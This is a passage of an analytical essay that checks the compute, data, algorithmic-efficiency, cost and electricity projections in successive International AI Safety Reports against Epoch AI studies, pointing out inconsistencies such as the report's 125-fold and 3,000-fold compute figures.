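| Chip production | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 | 5,000 to 250,000 |
| Training data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 | 3,000 to 10 million |
| Latency | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 | 150,000 to 5 million |

For chips, the central estimate is that manufacturers could supply one training run with the equivalent of 100 million H100s, enough for 9 × 10^29 FLOP. This is consistent with the hardware method from earlier in this section. In an 8-bit format, which is less precise but faster, an H100 performs about 2 × 10^15 operations per second. At 40% utilisation, 100 million of them would finish the run in about 130 days, within the assumed two to nine months.

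The latency constraint limits how quickly a model can be trained. Each batch of training tokens has to pass through the model's layers in order, first forwards and then backwards, and adding chips cannot reduce this delay below a certain minimum. Larger batches spread the delay over more tokens, but beyond a certain size each extra token in the batch teaches the model less. A very large model would therefore need too many batches, one after another, to finish training in time. The analysts expect power to limit training first, chips second and latency last.

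Epoch AI's "Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?" concludes that a training run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP will likely be feasible by 2030. Such a run would use about 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4, an increase as large as the one from GPT-2, the 2019 model that could write only rudimentary text, to GPT-4. Growth of 4x a year from GPT-4's release in March 2023 would reach that level around the start of 2030.

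The finding is about feasibility, and Epoch AI left open whether companies would spend the hundreds of billions of dollars required. Bengio kept this distinction in the 2025 report, calling continued scaling "likely feasible" but not guaranteed. He thought the pace would more likely than not become infeasible after the 2020s. After adding a second source, he also gave a wider range for the latency constraint, from 10,000 to 10 million times GPT-4's training compute. At the bottom of that range, latency would stop growth at the level the trend reaches in 2030.

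Epoch AI's later paper, *AI in 2030*, argues that exponential growth in compute, investment, data, hardware and energy will likely continue to 2030. It names three credible reasons why growth could depart from this trend: a change in investor sentiment or regulation, shortages of chips or energy, and a change in how companies develop AI, such as automating much of the research.

Other findings by Epoch AI suggest that the pace will be hard to sustain. About a third of the growth in frontier training compute since 2020 came from longer training runs, and Epoch AI considers runs much longer than a year unlikely under current conditions. If that third is measured on a logarithmic scale, compute would grow only about 2.8x a year from the remaining sources once runs stopped lengthening. Developers could compensate by building larger clusters faster or by spreading a run over several sites, as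 they did for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.5.

Chip supply is also growing more slowly than the compute used in the largest training runs. Epoch AI reported in 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5x a year since 2024. Training compute can grow 5x a year for a while if runs last longer or use a larger share of the world's chips. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20% to 30% of global AI compute in 2025, so there is some room for that share to grow, but it could not double every year for long.

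### 125-fold or 3,000-fold

Bengio and colleagues give two different projections for 2030 in the same section of the 2026 report. In the key information at the start, the part a busy official is most likely to read, they say that energy, chips and data would not impose hard limits on a 125-fold increase in compute for the largest models by 2030. On the next page, they project roughly 3,000 times more compute than today if the trend of 5x growth a year continues.

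The larger number is easy to trace because it has citations to Epoch AI's trends page and growth study, and five years of growth at 5x per year gives 3,125. Five years is a reasonable period if one counts from the end of 2025 to the end of 2030. The 125-fold figure has no citation. It matches three years of growth at the same rate (5 × 5 × 5), but three years from publication in February 2026 is only early 2029. The two numbers differ by a factor of 25, or two years of growth at 5x per year.

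They could be reconciled if they start from different dates. If the 125-fold increase began at the end of 2026, three years of growth would end in late 2029, consistent with "by 2030". That starting date would also fit the 2025 report, in which Bengio expected 100 times the compute of GPT-4 by the end of 2026 and 10,000 times by 2030, a further 100-fold increase. But the 2026 report does not give this starting date, and readers would naturally count from publication.

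Another possibility is that the 125-fold projection is a cautious estimate of what is feasible, while the larger one extends the trend. The wording allows this, since the text mentions hard limits only for the 125-fold projection. Over five years, however, that projection would mean growth of just 2.6x a year, and a few pages later the text describes growth at current rates as feasible until around 2030. A citation or a note on the calculation would show which explanation is correct.

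The table converts the projections into FLOP. It starts from Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, the largest known training run when the 2026 report appeared, and assumes five years of growth.

| Increase over Grok 4 | Size of run (FLOP) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 125-fold (key information) | 6 × 10^28 | 2.6x |
| 400-fold (Epoch AI's feasible run) | 2 × 10^29 | 3.3x |
| 3,000-fold (text) | 1.5 × 10^30 | 5x |

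Epoch AI's conclusion about 2030 lies between the two. A 3,000-fold increase would require a run more than seven times as large as the one Epoch AI considered likely to be feasible. Such a run could still be possible, because it falls within the estimated ranges for chips and for power across several regions, though it is near the top of the range for power. The 3,000-fold increase fits Epoch AI's conclusion better only if the baseline is lower. The 2026 report describes the largest runs as having "likely exceeded" 10^26 FLOP, and 3,000 times that is 3 × 10^29 FLOP, which is much closer to Epoch AI's conclusion.

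The mismatch arises because the 2026 section uses a higher growth rate than the previous edition but still relies on the same Epoch AI study, which examined whether growth of about 4x a year could continue. The section's technical supplement still states that existing growth rates imply a 10,000-fold increase over GPT-4 by 2030, a figure carried over from the previous edition. At 5x a year from March 2023 to the start of 2030, the increase would be about 57,000-fold. The supplement also mentions that chip production could support 100,000 times GPT-4's compute, but this is more than double Epoch AI's central estimate for chips, and power is the tighter limit.

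The smaller of the two projections is easier to defend as a five-year estimate, even though it lacks a source. Growth of 2.5x a year in chip supply would give an increase of about 100-fold over five years if companies kept dividing the chips as they do now. Growth of 2.8x a year, the rate that would remain if training runs stopped lengthening, would give roughly 190-fold. By Epoch AI's figures, a 3,000-fold increase would require developers to keep finding extra compute from larger shares of the supply, longer runs or faster chip production. Epoch AI's researchers expect exponential growth to continue, so they may disagree with this ranking.

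### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

The growth rate describes the largest models across the industry, and individual companies do not always follow it. OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, but GPT-5 did better on several benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions.

Bengio and colleagues use the pair as an example of algorithmic efficiency, which means getting the same or better performance from less compute. In the technical supplement, they note that OpenAI discontinued GPT-4.5 even though it had improved in line with scaling laws. More training compute had made the model better, but apparently not enough to justify its cost. They don't connect either observation to the projection of 5x annual growth, though both are relevant to whether companies will choose to increase compute that quickly.

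The trend continued despite GPT-5, because xAI had released Grok 4 a month earlier with more training compute than any other known model, raising the industry's maximum. But GPT-5 does weaken the link between training compute and capability. In 2023 an observer could reasonably guess that the best model was also among the largest. By 2025 a company could get further by improving how it refined a model after pre-training, or by letting the model work longer on each answer, and this longer work does not count as training compute. The final training run is also only part of a company's compute use. According to the 2026 report, most of AI companies' spending on compute goes to research and development, and much of that goes into experiments that never become products.

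Epoch AI did not take GPT-5 as a sign that scaling had ended. In the title of the article that Bengio and colleagues cite for the comparison, its researchers predicted that the drop would probably not recur with GPT-6. To check this prediction, outsiders need an estimate of GPT-6's training compute, which depends on what OpenAI discloses about the model's size, data or training chips.

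## Summarising data supply and algorithmic efficiency

Every full-length edition gives yearly growth rates for training dataset size and algorithmic efficiency, as well as for training compute. The rate for data has stayed at 2.5x a year since 2024. The range for algorithmic efficiency rose from 1.5x–3x a year in the 2024 interim report to 2x–6x in the 2026 report, although the evidence behind it hardly changed.

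### How fast datasets grow

Analysts measure a text dataset in tokens, each about 0.8 of an English word. Dataset size counts every token once, even if the model trains on the text several times. The D in the compute formula includes the repeats, so training twice on a dataset of 5 trillion tokens gives D = 10 trillion.

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022), an Epoch AI study later revised with data up to 2024, estimates dataset growth in the same way as for compute. In a sample of about 80 language models from Epoch AI's database, datasets grew about 2.4x a year (95% confidence interval 1.9x to 3.0x). The sample excludes GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra because their developers do not disclose how much data they used. Epoch AI inferred from estimates of their training compute that each model used about 13 trillion tokens, close to the size of the largest disclosed datasets.

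The interim report's figure of 2.5x a year is consistent with this, but Bengio also wrote in the main text that datasets had grown from around two billion tokens in 2017 to over three trillion in 2023, "growing approximately 10x every three years". The token counts imply growth of about 3.4x a year, and 10x every three years is about 2.2x a year, so the report gives three different growth rates.

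| Statement in the 2024 interim report | Growth per year | Growth over six years |
|---|---|---|
| 10x every three years | 2.15x | 100x |
| 2.5x a year | 2.5x | 240x |
| Two billion to three trillion tokens, 2017 to 2023 | 3.4x | 1,500x |

The first two rates are both well inside Epoch AI's interval, so the difference between them could come from rounding or a slightly different sample. The third is outside the interval because it was calculated from two end points instead of a line fitted through many models. The interim report's ten billion-fold rise in compute was calculated the same way. The first point is the modest dataset of the original Transformer, a 2017 translation model, and the second is one of the largest datasets of 2023. At 2.4x a year, a dataset of two billion tokens would have grown to about 380 billion in six years, an eighth of three trillion.

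In the 2025 report, Bengio kept both of the interim report's growth rates for dataset size, 2.5x a year and 10x every three years, again beside an example that implies faster growth. Bengio and colleagues gave only the 2.5x rate in 2026. Over five years, the interim report's figures imply a 46-fold increase at 10x every three years, a 98-fold increase at 2.5x a year, and an increase of about 440-fold at the rate in its example.

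### How much text there is

To estimate how much text developers could use, Villalobos and colleagues began with the indexed web, the pages that search engines list. They used the size of Google's index, about 250 billion pages, as a stand-in. An average page in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about four bytes. These central values give roughly 440 trillion tokens. The published median is 510 trillion because it comes from a simulation that allowed for the uncertainty in each value. The 95% interval is 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

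The study adjusts this raw stock for quality and repetition. Much web text is spam, duplicated or otherwise of little use for training, and the analysts judged from earlier filtering experiments that developers could use 10% to 40% of it after removing duplicates. Developers can also train on the same text more than once. Experiments by other researchers suggested that repetition could have the effect of at most 3 to 15 times as much data, and Villalobos and colleagues capped the gain at fivefold because higher values would need a very wasteful number of passes. With a fifth of the text usable and a fourfold gain from repetition, the study converts 510 trillion tokens into an effective stock of about 400 trillion.

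The analysts estimated that the stock of data grows by 0% to 10% a year. Google's index seems to have stayed about the same size for a decade, which is odd given how many pages people create.

### When the text runs out

The largest datasets in 2024 had around 10 trillion tokens, so the effective stock was about 40 times larger. If demand grew 2.4x a year, it would catch up in a little over four years, in 2028. 2028 is also the median date in the full model, which gives equal weight to the historical trend and a projection based on compute. Villalobos and colleagues expect developers to reach the limit between 2026 and 2032, or a year or two earlier if they "overtrain" their models. Overtraining means using more data than is optimal for a given amount of compute, to get a smaller model that is cheaper to run.

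The range is only six years, despite such uncertain inputs, because datasets grow exponentially. The top of the interval for the indexed web is 16 times the bottom, but at 2.4x a year datasets grow 16-fold in just over three years. Switching between the interim report's three growth rates also moves the date only from about 2027 to late 2028. For the same reason, a remedy that doubles the supply of text once delays the shortage by less than ten months.

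The date also depends on compute. When a developer divides compute optimally between model size and data, the amount of data grows with the square root of compute. Villalobos and colleagues use the formula

D = √(20/6 × C)

where 20 is the optimal number of tokens per parameter and 6 comes from the compute formula. The effective stock of 400 trillion tokens is therefore enough for a training run of about 5 × 10^28 FLOP. Epoch AI considers a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP likely to be feasible by 2030, but by this formula it would need about 820 trillion tokens, twice the effective stock.

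The same check applies to the 2026 report's two compute projections. A 125-fold increase over Grok 4 comes to about 6 × 10^28 FLOP, almost exactly the amount at which training would use up the stock of public human text. That is roughly consistent with the claim in the key information that compute could grow that much without hitting hard limits in data. A 3,000-fold increase would need more than 2,000 trillion tokens, over five times the stock, so it would require a great deal of other data.

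### Remedies in each edition

The editions changed how they described the limit and what developers could do about it.

| Edition | Limit on text | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 interim report | Shortages could slow scaling by 2030, in the view of some experts | Repeated passes, synthetic data, other kinds of data |
| 2025 report | Demand could exhaust human-written internet text by 2030 | Images, audio and video; synthetic data |
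| 2026 report | About 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text, with datasets approaching this limit | Images, video and sensor data; synthetic data that developers can check |

In the interim report, Bengio cited evidence that training on the same text four times is worth roughly as much as having four times the data, with declining benefits after that. The later editions' discussions of data no longer include repetition among the remedies for a shortage. This makes sense if readers are to use Epoch AI's exhaustion date, because the effective stock of data behind that date already includes the gain from repetition. Counting the gain again would make the date more than a year and a half too late.

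The 2026 report's figure of 10 trillion tokens is hard to reconcile with the other evidence. Meta had already trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens in 2024, so datasets had passed the supposed limit about two years before the report described them as approaching it. Epoch AI's estimate of the effective stock is 40 times as large. The report's figure may cover only text selected much more strictly, since a tenth of Common Crawl's estimated 130 trillion tokens would be 13 trillion. But the text does not define "high-quality", and an official who read only the technical supplement could conclude that developers had almost run out of text.

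Training on other media (multimodal training) would in theory add a lot of data. Bengio and colleagues estimate that video could supply 10^15 to 10^16 tokens, and suggest that sensors in connected devices could add 10^17 a year. They warn that a frame of video carries less meaning than a paragraph of text. Villalobos and colleagues were more pessimistic about quantity, with central estimates equivalent to 300 trillion text tokens for images and 1,350 trillion for video. Even if all of this were as useful as web text, it would delay the shortage by only about 20 months at the historical growth rate. They concluded that images and video could not prevent a bottleneck.

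The 2025 report was more optimistic. Bengio cited estimates that multimodal data could support training runs a thousand to ten million times larger than GPT-4's, and added that this requires "roughly ten times the data". By the square-root rule, ten times the data supports only a hundredfold increase in compute. A thousandfold increase needs about 30 times the data, and a ten-million-fold increase about 3,000 times. The conclusion that there is probably enough data until 2030 may still be right, but the tenfold figure is much too low for training runs of this size.

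Private messages and closed social media platforms contain more text, perhaps enough to bring the total to 3,000 trillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that this would delay the exhaustion of training data by about a year and a half, but doubted that developers could use most of it, because of privacy law and because competing companies control the platforms. Paying people to write would be even less practical, since ten million people typing for eight hours a day would produce about 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

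That leaves synthetic data, which AI models generate. OpenAI's models were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day in 2024, or about 36 trillion a year. Whether this output is useful for training depends on whether it can be checked. A program can test proofs or code and discard the failures, but no such test exists for an essay or a business strategy. Models that learn from unchecked output can gradually lose the variety of the original human text, a problem known as model collapse.

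The evidence on synthetic data improved between editions. In 2024, Bengio reported concerns that it might not improve capabilities as much as real data. In the 2025 report, he cited OpenAI's o1, which had become better at reasoning and programming largely by learning from its own attempts at problems. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues described the same approach in newer models, but said that extending it to subjects without checkable answers was still largely theoretical. A shortage of human text therefore looks much less serious for mathematics and software than it did in 2024, though whether the same is true for other subjects remains an open question.

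Villalobos and colleagues themselves expect developers to get past the bottleneck, partly because better training methods need less data. The other estimate in this section, of how quickly those methods improve, is considerably less certain.

### Measuring algorithmic efficiency

Newer models usually have both better methods and more compute, so analysts have to separate the two effects to measure algorithmic efficiency. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) separates them statistically, using results for about 230 models from 2012 to 2023. The models were all tested on predicting text from Wikipedia or the Penn Treebank, an older collection, which allowed comparison across the whole period.

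The method begins with a scaling law for a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N and D are the same as in the compute formula, E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, and the other letters are constants. The equation does not account for better methods, so Ho and colleagues replaced N and D with "effective" quantities that grow by a fixed percentage every year. A newer model then performs as if it had more parameters and data than it does. They fitted the equation to the results to find these growth rates.

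Compute is proportional to parameters times data (N × D), so the growth rates of effective parameters and effective data add. For example, if each doubled every 16 months, effective compute would double every eight months. After eight months, a developer could then match an old result with half the compute.

The study's median estimate of the halving time is also roughly eight months (8.4, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 14). Halving every eight months makes training about 2.8 times as efficient each year (2^(12/8)). A halving time of 5 months gives about 5.3x a year, and one of 14 months gives about 1.8x. The lower end of the interval is 4.5 months before rounding, which gives 6.3x.

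The estimate covers only pre-training. It leaves out later refinement and techniques such as letting a model reason in steps, although Bengio reported in 2024 that many of these improved benchmark results more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some more than a twentyfold increase would have. Ho and colleagues also had to choose among about 90 versions of their equation. The one they preferred assumes that better methods help small and large models by the same factor. Versions in which the exponents α and β differed or changed over time predicted held-out results almost as well, so Ho and colleagues could not tell from the data whether that assumption is true.

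### From 1.5x to 3x, to 2x to 6x

The rates in the three editions look like a trend towards faster progress.

| Edition | Efficiency gain per year | What it would add up to |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 interim report | 1.5x to 3x | 3x to 20x by the end of 2026 |
| 2025 report | 3x, with "higher uncertainty" | 27x by the end of 2026 |
| 2026 report | 2x to 6x | 10x to 100x less compute by 2030 |

The figures in the two editions measure different things. The interim report gives a range across image classification, game-playing and language modelling, in which efficiency had improved tenfold every two to five years, or 1.6x to 3.2x a year. Image classification was near the bottom of that range, with efficiency doubling every 16 months (1.7x a year), and language modelling was near the top. The 2025 report gives only the language modelling figure, rounded to 3x a year.

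Bengio and colleagues attribute the 2026 range to "a 2024 study". They do not name it in the text, but the range matches the confidence interval of Ho and colleagues, 1.8x to 6.3x, when rounded. The central estimate is still 3x a year, which they mention near the end of the section along with a range of 2x to 6x that is consistent with the studies. So the range moved upwards because the writers replaced a spread between fields with the statistical uncertainty for one field. All three editions rely on the same data for language models, which end in 2023.

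Giving the range was an improvement, because the single figure of 3x in the 2025 report left out most of the uncertainty. But the key information of the 2026 report gives the range without the 3x estimate and describes it as a projection of future progress. Few policymakers would guess that the range is based on how well models predicted Wikipedia articles.

The projections also need correcting. The 2025 report projects that efficiency would rise 27-fold by the end of 2026, which matches growth of 3x a year from the end of 2023 but exceeds the top of the range the interim report gave for the same date. The 2026 report makes a larger error when it says that progress at the "upper bound" of current estimates could let developers match a given capability with 10 to 100 times less compute by 2030. At the upper bound of 6x a year, the compute needed would fall about 1,300-fold in four years. A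 reduction of 10 to 100 times fits progress of 2x or 3x a year, the lower half of the range.

The rate at which algorithmic efficiency improves matters for any rule that regulates models based on their training compute. Suppose training a model takes 10^26 FLOP today. Two years later, a developer could match it with 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP if efficiency doubled every year, or with about 3 × 10^24 FLOP if it grew sixfold every year. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP would cover the new model only in the first case.

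### Whether there is a single rate

Work published shortly before the 2026 report suggests that the uncertainty is much wider than the report's range of 2x to 6x. In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated the rate at about 6x a year, with a range from 1x to 50x. Its central estimate was at the top of the range that governments received two months later. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced AI, estimated catch-up progress at 16x to 60x a year. Catch-up progress is how fast the compute needed to match an existing level of capability falls after someone has first reached it.

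Catch-up progress can be faster than progress at the frontier because followers have options that pioneers lack, such as training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. A high rate of catch-up therefore does not mean that the leading developers are improving their own methods 16-fold or more each year. But the catch-up rate is more relevant to a government worried about how soon a capability will spread, and none of the editions gives it separately.

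In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) question Ho and colleagues' measurement, which implies a total efficiency gain of about 22,000-fold from 2012 to 2023. The team, which includes Neil Thompson, a co-author of the earlier study, tried to find out which inventions had produced this gain. They took a small modern language model, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same performance. Most changes made less than a twofold difference. Multiplying the individual gains predicted a 21.7-fold improvement over an older kind of network, but the actual combined gain was 7.9-fold. Even with a generous allowance for inventions they had not tested, they could explain less than a 100-fold gain for small models.

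They argue that most of the rest came from two changes whose benefits grow with scale. The first was the switch from LSTMs, networks that process text one token at a time, to the Transformer, which today's language models use. In their experiments, the Transformer needed about 8 times less compute than an LSTM to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a better one. By extrapolation, the gap would be about 77-fold at the amounts of compute typical of 2017. The second was a 2022 finding, known as Chinchilla scaling, that developers had been making models too large and training them on too little data.

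Extrapolating to 2023 levels of compute, the study accounts for a total gain of 3,360-fold and attributes 88% of it, on a logarithmic scale, to the two changes. If this is right, efficiency has no single yearly rate of improvement. The gain looks large and steady when analysts compare ever bigger Transformers with the LSTM, but could be zero if they used another starting point. Much of the progress that seems to come from new ideas would come from old ones, whose benefit grew as companies bought more compute.

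The extrapolation is long because the largest models in the experiments had 29 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than leading models. Nobody knows for certain which developers followed the older advice on model size, and the study doesn't cover methods invented since 2023. Its challenge to the average rate is also milder than it first appears. A 3,360-fold gain spread evenly over eleven years is about 2.1x a year, compared with 2.5x for a 22,000-fold gain, and both rates are within the 2026 report's range.

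The stronger objection is that Bengio and colleagues treat compute and algorithmic progress as separate sources of improvement. They write that if compute growth slows, capability gains would depend more heavily on algorithmic progress. But if the benefits of better methods depend on scale, a slowdown in compute would reduce the gains from both. Small developers would also gain much less from published methods than the average rate suggests, so compute thresholds would stay useful for longer than in the earlier example. Bengio had noted in the 2025 report that some innovations work better at larger scale, but did not apply the point to the 3x rate.

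The 2026 report's range is one study's margin of error and assumes that a single rate exists, so it does not convey this dispute. Later studies differ on what to measure and on whether the rate depends on a developer's size. Bengio and colleagues call the estimates "highly uncertain" but attribute this to limited data, which suggests that more measurements would solve the problem. They may have finished most of the text before the late-2025 estimates appeared, but they could still have put the 3x estimate in the key information, with a note that it describes pre-training up to 2023 and may not hold for small developers or for those catching up.

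## Summarising cost, investment and electricity

Larger training runs cost more money and use more electricity, and every full-length edition treats both as possible limits on AI progress. The dollar figures are hard to compare because analysts count costs in different ways. One study puts the cost of GPT-4 at $40 million by one measure and $800 million by another.

### How analysts estimate the cost of a run

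AI companies rarely publish what they spend on a single model, so analysts start their estimates from the chips. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) combined Epoch AI's model database with 142 historical prices for buying or renting AI hardware. Most of the team worked at Epoch AI and the rest at Stanford.

Their preferred method is amortisation, which charges a training run only for the value that the hardware loses while the run lasts. They assume that hardware loses about 28% of its value in a year, because newer chips offer more performance for the money. The hardware cost is then about

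V × H / 8,760 × 0.32

where V is the value of one chip at the start of training (including its share of the servers and network), H is the number of chips times the hours of training, and 8,760 is the number of hours in a year. The 0.32 is the 28% loss expressed as a continuous rate. Hardware worth $1 billion that trains a model for 90 days therefore adds about $80 million to the cost of the run. Electricity comes on top.

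A simpler method multiplies the same chip-hours by the public price of renting a chip from a cloud provider. Its estimates are about twice as high on average. Cottier and colleagues expect this method to overestimate costs, because leading developers usually own their chips or negotiate private rates.

Both methods cover only the final training run. To estimate the cost of developing a whole model, the team added staff and the computing used for experiments, failed attempts and later refinement. They assumed that total compute was 1.2 to 4 times that of the final run. In the four models they studied this way, including GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra, staff made up 29% to 49% of the total cost. The staff estimates are rough because, for three of the models, the team assumed that each listed contributor had spent between 5% and 80% of a full-time job on the project.

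| Measure | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Amortised cost | Hardware value lost in the final run, plus energy | $40 million for GPT-4 |
| Cloud price | Public rental price of the chips | About twice the amortised cost |
| Development cost | Final run, experiments and staff | Staff are 29% to 49% of the total |
| Purchase price | All the hardware, bought in advance | $800 million for GPT-4 |

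Amortised cost suits a company that will keep using its chips after the training run. The purchase price is more useful to a government that wants to know who could enter the market, because a newcomer has to raise that sum before training anything. Amortised cost understates the risk to the owner, who would lose much more than $40 million if demand for the chips collapsed.

### How fast costs are growing

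The amortised cost of training models that ranked in the top ten for training compute at release has grown 2.4x a year since 2016 (90% confidence interval 2.0x to 2.9x). Growth is 2.5x a year when costs are calculated from cloud prices, so the choice of method hardly affects the trend, even though one method gives costs twice as high as the other. The choice of models affects the trend more. Growth rose to about 3x a year when Cottier and colleagues left out models trained on Google's own chips, whose costs they had to estimate.

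In the 2025 report's section on coming years, Bengio gave yearly growth rates for five other trends but none for cost. He argued that investment was the main driver of growth in compute, because compute had grown about 4x a year while the amount a dollar could buy had grown only 1.35x a year. Dividing these rates implies that spending on training grew about 3x a year, slightly above the study's confidence interval. The two estimates may still be compatible, because the 1.35x figure probably leaves out the additional hardware gains of 10x to 100x that the interim report had mentioned, which came from specialised circuits and less precise number formats.

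Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) now estimates that training costs grow 3.5x a year. This is close to what its other figures imply, since compute for frontier language models has grown 5x a year and chip performance per dollar 1.49x. As with the compute rates, the estimate may have risen because it covers different models and a later period.

Cottier and colleagues projected that the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. Using the two ends of their confidence interval gives roughly $560 million and $2.3 billion. Dror Poleg, who charts Epoch AI's cost estimates on his website, found that by July 2026 the highest estimate had grown roughly tenfold since GPT-4, to about $400 million. The projected trend would have reached about $740 million by then. Epoch AI has cost estimates for only some models, so the true maximum may be higher, but based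 on public estimates, costs are below the projection.

### Where the reports' dollar figures come from

In the interim report, Bengio wrote that large technology companies had enough cash to make the latest training runs 100 to 1,000 times larger. He cited Alphabet's annual report for 2022, which can show how much cash the company had. But the calculation also depends on the cost of a training run, and he gave no figure or source for that.

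Whether the claim holds depends heavily on how cost is measured. At constant prices, a run 1,000 times as large as GPT-4's would have an amortised cost of $40 billion, which a few companies could afford. Buying the hardware for it would cost $800 billion, more than any company holds in cash. Even a run 100 times as large, the lower end of the claim, would require $80 billion of hardware. The claim is therefore reasonable for companies that already own many chips or can use new ones for other work, but the upper end is too optimistic if a company has to buy all the hardware for a single run.

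By 2026 the report included dollar figures for training. Bengio and colleagues write that current frontier runs cost approximately $500 million "in computational resources alone", and that the next generation will probably require $1 billion to $10 billion. They cite two Epoch AI pages, an earlier version of the trends page and an analysis of what it took to train Grok 4. Grok 4 was the largest known training run, so $500 million is better read as the cost of the most expensive run than as typical of frontier models. Bengio and colleagues do not say whether the figure is an amortised cost or a rental price, which could change it by a factor of two. If developers need 1.2 to 4 times the compute of the final run, as Cottier and colleagues assumed, total computing costs for such a model would be $600 million to $2 billion, excluding salaries.

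The range for the next generation is too wide to be very useful as a forecast. If costs grew 3.5x a year from Grok 4's release in July 2025, they would pass $1 billion around the time the 2026 report came out and $10 billion near the end of 2027. At 2.4x a year, they would reach $10 billion in late 2028. "Next-generation" could therefore mean models that companies were already training or models two or three years away.

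Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, expected these sums sooner. Cottier and colleagues cite his claim that developers would probably spend close to $1 billion on a single training run in 2024 and up to $10 billion within the following two years. Public estimates of spending are far lower. Companies may have spent more without disclosing it, or Amodei may have counted costs that Epoch AI leaves out, but the gap is a reason to treat executives' cost forecasts with caution.

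### Announced investment and revenue

As evidence that companies will pay for more compute, the 2026 report cites plans by Meta to spend $65 billion and by OpenAI to spend $500 billion. Meta's figure comes from a January 2025 Reuters article, which reports that the company would spend "up to" that amount that year. OpenAI's comes from Epoch AI's database of data centres, and the 2026 report doesn't state what period it covers or whose money it is. Readers therefore can't convert OpenAI's figure into yearly spending or compare it with Meta's.

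Neither number is a record of money spent. Meta's was an upper limit for a year that had already ended when the 2026 report appeared. OpenAI's was an intention, which a company can delay, shrink or pass on to partners if it can't raise the funds. The report's other descriptions of the total vary. The key information refers to announced investments of "more than $100 billion", while the updates at the end of the same section refer to hundreds of billions. Both are correct, but an official who read only the key information would think the total was much smaller.

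The chips and data centres that companies have already bought and built are stronger evidence. Epoch AI's rate of 2.5x a year for growth in chip supply implies that spending on chips has grown about 1.7x a year, after allowing for improved performance per dollar. Companies are therefore investing more, but their spending on chips is growing more slowly than the cost of the largest training runs. The largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of about 1.5 million H100 chips. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to have more than twice that capacity by January 2028, but part of the site is still only planned.

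Investments of this size are compatible with training runs of $500 million. The hardware for GPT-4 cost about 20 times as much as the training run. At the same ratio, a $500 million run would need $10 billion of hardware. The ratio varies with the age of the chips and the length of training.

Continued investment depends on revenue, for which Bengio and colleagues use an Epoch AI chart of major AI companies' estimated annualised revenue since 2023. Annualised revenue scales up income from a short recent period to a full year. For a fast-growing company, this figure is higher than revenue over the past twelve months, and a single good month can inflate it. It also leaves out costs, so a company's revenue can grow rapidly while the company loses money on every new data centre.

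The report uses the chart to illustrate a warning that companies may sharply reduce investment if it fails to generate revenue. Readers would need to see spending next to revenue to judge that risk. The amortisation method gives a sense of how much revenue companies need to cover their spending. If Meta had spent all $65 billion on hardware that lost 28% of its value a year, it would have lost about $18 billion in the first year. The real figure would be lower because part of such a budget pays for land and buildings, which last longer than chips.

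### Electricity for AI and for data centres

In the interim report, Bengio projected that AI computation worldwide would need at least 70 terawatt-hours (TWh), or 70 billion kilowatt-hours, of electricity in 2026, about as much as Austria or Finland uses in a year. That is an average of 8 gigawatts (GW). His source was *Electricity 2024*, a forecast by the International Energy Agency, an intergovernmental organisation. The 2025 report kept the comparison with Austria or Finland but dropped the number. The 2026 report's section on future capabilities mentions energy as a possible bottleneck but does not project AI's total consumption.

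The 70 TWh projection covers only AI. Data centres also store files, host websites and process payments, and a meter usually records the electricity for the whole building. Analysts therefore have to estimate AI's share, for example from the number of AI chips and the power each one draws. Comparing the projection with a total for all data centres would make AI's consumption look far higher than projected.

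The projection of 70 TWh can be roughly checked before the year ends. Epoch AI describes the largest AI data centres as approaching a gigawatt, and a 1 GW site running at full power all year would use 8.8 TWh. Eight such sites would reach the projection, without counting smaller ones. This makes 70 TWh look modest, though confirming it would take a worldwide count of AI chips and data on how heavily companies use them. Since Bengio wrote "at least", only a lower total would prove him wrong, but a government planning its grid would have needed an upper estimate too.

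Bengio also made predictions about single training runs, for which the relevant quantity is power at one site. In 2024 he wrote that a data centre supplied with 960 megawatts could support a run with around 100 times the compute of GPT-4. Colossus 2 suggests that he was right, since 1.5 million H100 equivalents at 40% utilisation would complete a run of that size in about 40 days.

The 2025 report estimated that the largest runs in 2030 would need 1 to 5 GW. Companies already have sites with almost 1 GW of capacity, about four years early, although nobody outside them knows whether any single run has used a whole site. If a run used 1 GW today and run length stayed the same, the report's growth rate of 3x a year for training energy would take it past 5 GW in about 18 months. Either growth in power use will slow or the 2030 estimate is too low.

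### Money and power as limits

Electricity made up only 2% to 6% of the cost of developing the four models that Cottier and colleagues examined, so developers would pay only slightly more if its price doubled. A lack of supply could stop them, however, because a training site needs an enormous amount of power in one place. Bengio warned in 2024 that planning, approving and building new transmission lines takes a long time. Epoch AI now finds that companies can build gigawatt-scale data centres in about two years, so the delay has been less of an obstacle than he suggested, at least for the sites that have gone ahead.

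The reports' treatment of investment changed between 2024 and 2026. The 2024 report focused mainly on whether companies could afford larger training runs. The 2025 report listed financial capital among the reasons the pace of growth might not last beyond the 2020s, though it is too early to check this. The 2026 report focused more on whether companies would want to keep investing. It cited low consumer trust and businesses that struggle to adopt AI, and described the investments as a bet on uncertain returns.

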